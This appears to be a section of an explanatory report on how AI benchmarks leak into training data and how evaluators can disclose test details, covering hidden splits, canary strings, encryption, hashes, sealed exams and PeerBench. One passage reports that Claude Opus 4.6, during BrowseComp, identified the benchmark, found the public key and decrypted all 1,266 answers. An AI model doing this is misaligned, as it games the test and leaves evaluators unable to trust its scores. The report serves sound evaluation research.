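Evaluators should also publish who can see the questions, which they can do without revealing the questions themselves. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. In a statement reproduced in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, and that its contract had limited what it could disclose.

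The 50 withheld problems provide only a weak check. If a model's true success rate were about 50% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points between its scores on the 50 withheld problems and the other 250, so only a large advantage from access would be detectable.

### Splitting a test into public and hidden parts

Publishing a larger part of the test gives outsiders more cases to study and can also help the evaluator detect contamination. *NitiBench+*, the test of Thai law, has 1,670 cases. Its makers publish 498, use 500 hidden ones for the leaderboard, and keep 672 in reserve in case the hidden part leaks. They drew the public and hidden cases in the same way from 17 areas of law and ensured that no public case shared a question with a hidden one.

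For 13 open-weight models, scores on the public and hidden parts of the test differed by an average of 0.05 points on a 10-point scale, and never by more than 0.16. If a later model scored 6.5 on the public part and 5.7 on the hidden part, the gap of 0.8 would be five times the largest seen in those models, so the later model would probably have trained on the public cases. A gap slightly above 0.16 would be weaker evidence, especially for models that answered each case only once instead of three times.

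The makers released the rubric, the judges' prompt and the rules for matching citations, but not the harness or the search tool. Outsiders can therefore test how well a model answers from memory or with the relevant law supplied, but they can't reproduce the setting used for the ranking, in which models search for the law themselves.

*GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger split, publishing 16,857 of its 21,805 Greek exam questions and keeping 4,948 for a private leaderboard. With so many questions, a smaller gap between a model's scores on the two parts is informative. For a model that scores 80%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.3 points. With 500 questions in each part, chance could produce a gap of 5 points.

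Models' public and private scores on GreekMMLU had correlations above 0.98 in every subject group. This is good evidence that the two parts are similar, but a correlation can stay high even when public scores are inflated. If 60 models had identical scores on both parts, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and one average model then gained 15 points on the public part, the correlation would still be about 0.99. If every model gained 15 points there, it would stay at exactly 1. Evaluators should therefore track the gap between each model's public and private scores and compare it with the gap they measured when the test was new.

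A model that scores the same on the public and private questions may have trained on neither set or on both. GreekMMLU's private questions, like its public ones, came from publicly available exams. Its makers argue that the exams were mostly in file formats that web collections for training usually leave out. If a developer did collect them, both scores would rise together.

Hidden parts of a test can also leak later, when models take it. Burkert and colleagues ask for terms that forbid companies from training on M-GATE's items or keeping them, but not every company offers such terms. The team also doesn't replace the items, so their exposure grows with each new model tested.

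Test data can also reach outside companies through the models used to build and grade a test. Claude Fable 5 extracted the questions and the courts' answers for NitiBench+, and judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded the replies. These companies' systems have therefore processed cases from the hidden part and the reserve, though this is not evidence that anyone trained on them. A list of everyone with access to the test data should include the companies whose models helped build or grade the test.

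### Canaries, encryption and hashes

NitiBench+ also puts a canary string in every released file, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. If a model can complete the string without help, it was probably trained on one of the files or on a page that quotes the string.

A canary string keeps a test out of training data only if developers filter out documents that contain it, and the filter will miss a blog post that copies the questions without the string. So if a model can't recite the string, that isn't evidence that it never saw the test.

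Jacovi and colleagues (2023) proposed stronger protections, which Burkert and colleagues summarise as withholding or encrypting test data and demanding guarantees that companies won't train on it. Encryption keeps web crawlers from accidentally collecting readable questions. If the key is also public, encryption protects much less against a model that can browse and write code.

BrowseComp's answers were encrypted this way. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the test, raised the possibility that a question came from a benchmark. It worked through a list of known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the encryption method and the password in the public source code. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Evaluators who test models with web access should keep the key offline or withhold the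 answers.

Withholding the answers is simple when a program does the scoring. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images, has public data and evaluation code, but the correct answers stay on the leaderboard's server. Developers upload their models' responses and receive scores, though they can still have experts answer the public questions.

A published hash solves a different problem, which is that an evaluator could quietly change a test after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. Before the test, the evaluator publishes

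h = H(r, T, F),

where H is the hash function, T is the test, F is the scoring program and r is a long random number. After the test, the evaluator releases r, T and F, and anyone can check that they produce the same h. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, somebody who knew everything except a key of 20 yes-or-no answers could try all of the roughly one million possibilities until one matched.

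A matching hash proves that the test and scoring program are the ones the evaluator committed to, but not that the questions were good, that they stayed secret, or that the published scores came from running the test. An evaluator could also commit to ten tests and later reveal only the one on which a favoured model did best. A public register of every hash would expose this, because nine hashes would have no published test to match.

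### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, combine several of these protections in a proposed event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

1. Organisers publish the rules and a syllabus, and invite people to submit difficult tasks. Participants don't learn even what type of task to expect.
2. A small committee selects the tasks, seals them in an encrypted archive and publishes its hash.
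3. Developers hand over their models, or commit to a particular version that the organisers can reach online.
4. The organisers run every model in one harness.
5. They publish the scores, and then the tasks, scoring code and harness.

Developers can still try many versions privately and enter the best one. But they have to choose before they see any results from the sealed tasks, so they can't pick a version because it scored well on those tasks by chance. If each developer gets only one entry, this removes the main problem with Meta's 27 versions on Chatbot Arena.

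The event would need a lot of skilled labour. Task authors have to produce original work, keep it secret, and stay out of the competition. The organisers need rules on conflicts of interest and a way to deal with faults. If they discover a scoring bug, they have to disclose it and run every model again. All the tasks become public afterwards, so the next event needs a completely new set, and comparing scores between years will be difficult.

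The small number of tasks is probably the biggest weakness. With ten tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, and a different committee might have chosen tasks that suited another model. Cruz and Aji recommend reporting each task separately for this reason.

The organisers also can't see what happens behind a company's online service, which might use hidden tools or switch models. Cruz and Aji therefore want to report results from these services separately from results for models that the organisers run themselves. Separating them is honest, but the strongest guarantees would then not cover the leading closed models, which most people want to compare.

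The harness settings also affect what the exam can measure. The proposal, which nobody has yet carried out, includes an example syllabus that allows 30 seconds per item and 1,000 characters of output. An exam with those limits would be a poor test of long projects. FrontierMath Erdős, by comparison, allows a model 72 hours per problem.

### Tests written by peers

An annual exam is too slow for comparing models released this month. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, a continuous alternative, and have built a prototype. Contributors write private tests with scoring programs, commit to them with a hash, and run them on all registered models. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. The system keeps a limited stock of live tests and publishes retired tests with the models' answers.

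Better tests count for more in a model's score. If q is the average rating and ρ is the contributor's reputation, the weight is

w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}.

A contributor's reputation is the sum of the ratings of their past tests, plus bonuses for verified expertise, so it rewards quantity as well as quality. An established contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6 for a test rated 0, almost as much as the 0.7 that a newcomer with no reputation gets for a clearly better test rated 1.

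A more serious flaw in the reviewer system is that a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see one another's ratings of the same test. The safe choice is therefore to copy earlier ratings. A reviewer who alone notices a wrong answer key would lose reputation by reporting it. Two friends in a group of three could also decide the result.

Reviewers also see only a small random portion of each live test. If 5% of a contributor's items were faulty and the reviewers saw ten, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. PeerBench shows these items as images to prevent copying, but this gives little protection now that models can read images. In the full proposal, contributors and reviewers put down a deposit they can lose for misconduct. This could deter cheats, but also honest experts who don't want to risk money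 on a volunteer job.

Wohnig and colleagues describe a conflict between speed and fairness. If PeerBench scores a new model immediately, its developer may already have seen the live tests when an earlier model took them. Making all models wait and take a new test together is fairer, but it makes models from different rounds harder to compare. The prototype prioritises immediate scoring, so a new model's score becomes reliable only once all the tests older than the model have been retired.

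PeerBench could cover more subjects than one committee can. But until someone shows that its reviewers catch bad tests and collusion, its scores are better suited to finding models worth testing further than to deciding which model is best.

### Matching disclosure to the purpose

What evaluators should publish depends on how people will use the scores. A researcher who studies why models fail needs the full questions and answers, and can accept some contamination to get them. A buyer mostly needs to know whether the test resembles their own work.

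Evaluators have reasons besides contamination to withhold material from safety tests. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can recognise malicious add-ons for AI agents, provides a readable public text for each of its 9,740 entries but releases the original packages only where licences and safety limits allow. Outsiders can reproduce the main analyses without a complete collection of working attacks.

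| Purpose | Publish to everyone | Keep restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Research into why models fail | A large public part with answer keys, scoring code, harness and full logs | A matched hidden part, to check the final claims |
| Public rankings | Scoring rule, weights, change log, everyone with access, number of versions each developer tested, and each model's gap between public and hidden scores | Live items, until the evaluator retires and releases them |
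| Purchasing | Validity evidence from similar work, randomly chosen samples, harness settings, costs and common types of failure | A few dozen tasks from the buyer's own records, which the buyer runs privately |
| Decisions about whether a model is safe to release | Construct, pass mark set in advance, a hash of the test, and the auditors' names, funding and findings | All items and logs, which independent auditors can read in full, and any details that would help an attacker |
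| A one-off claim of a major advance | Rules and a hash beforehand, then all tasks, answers and logs | Nothing once the scores are out, apart from dangerous material |
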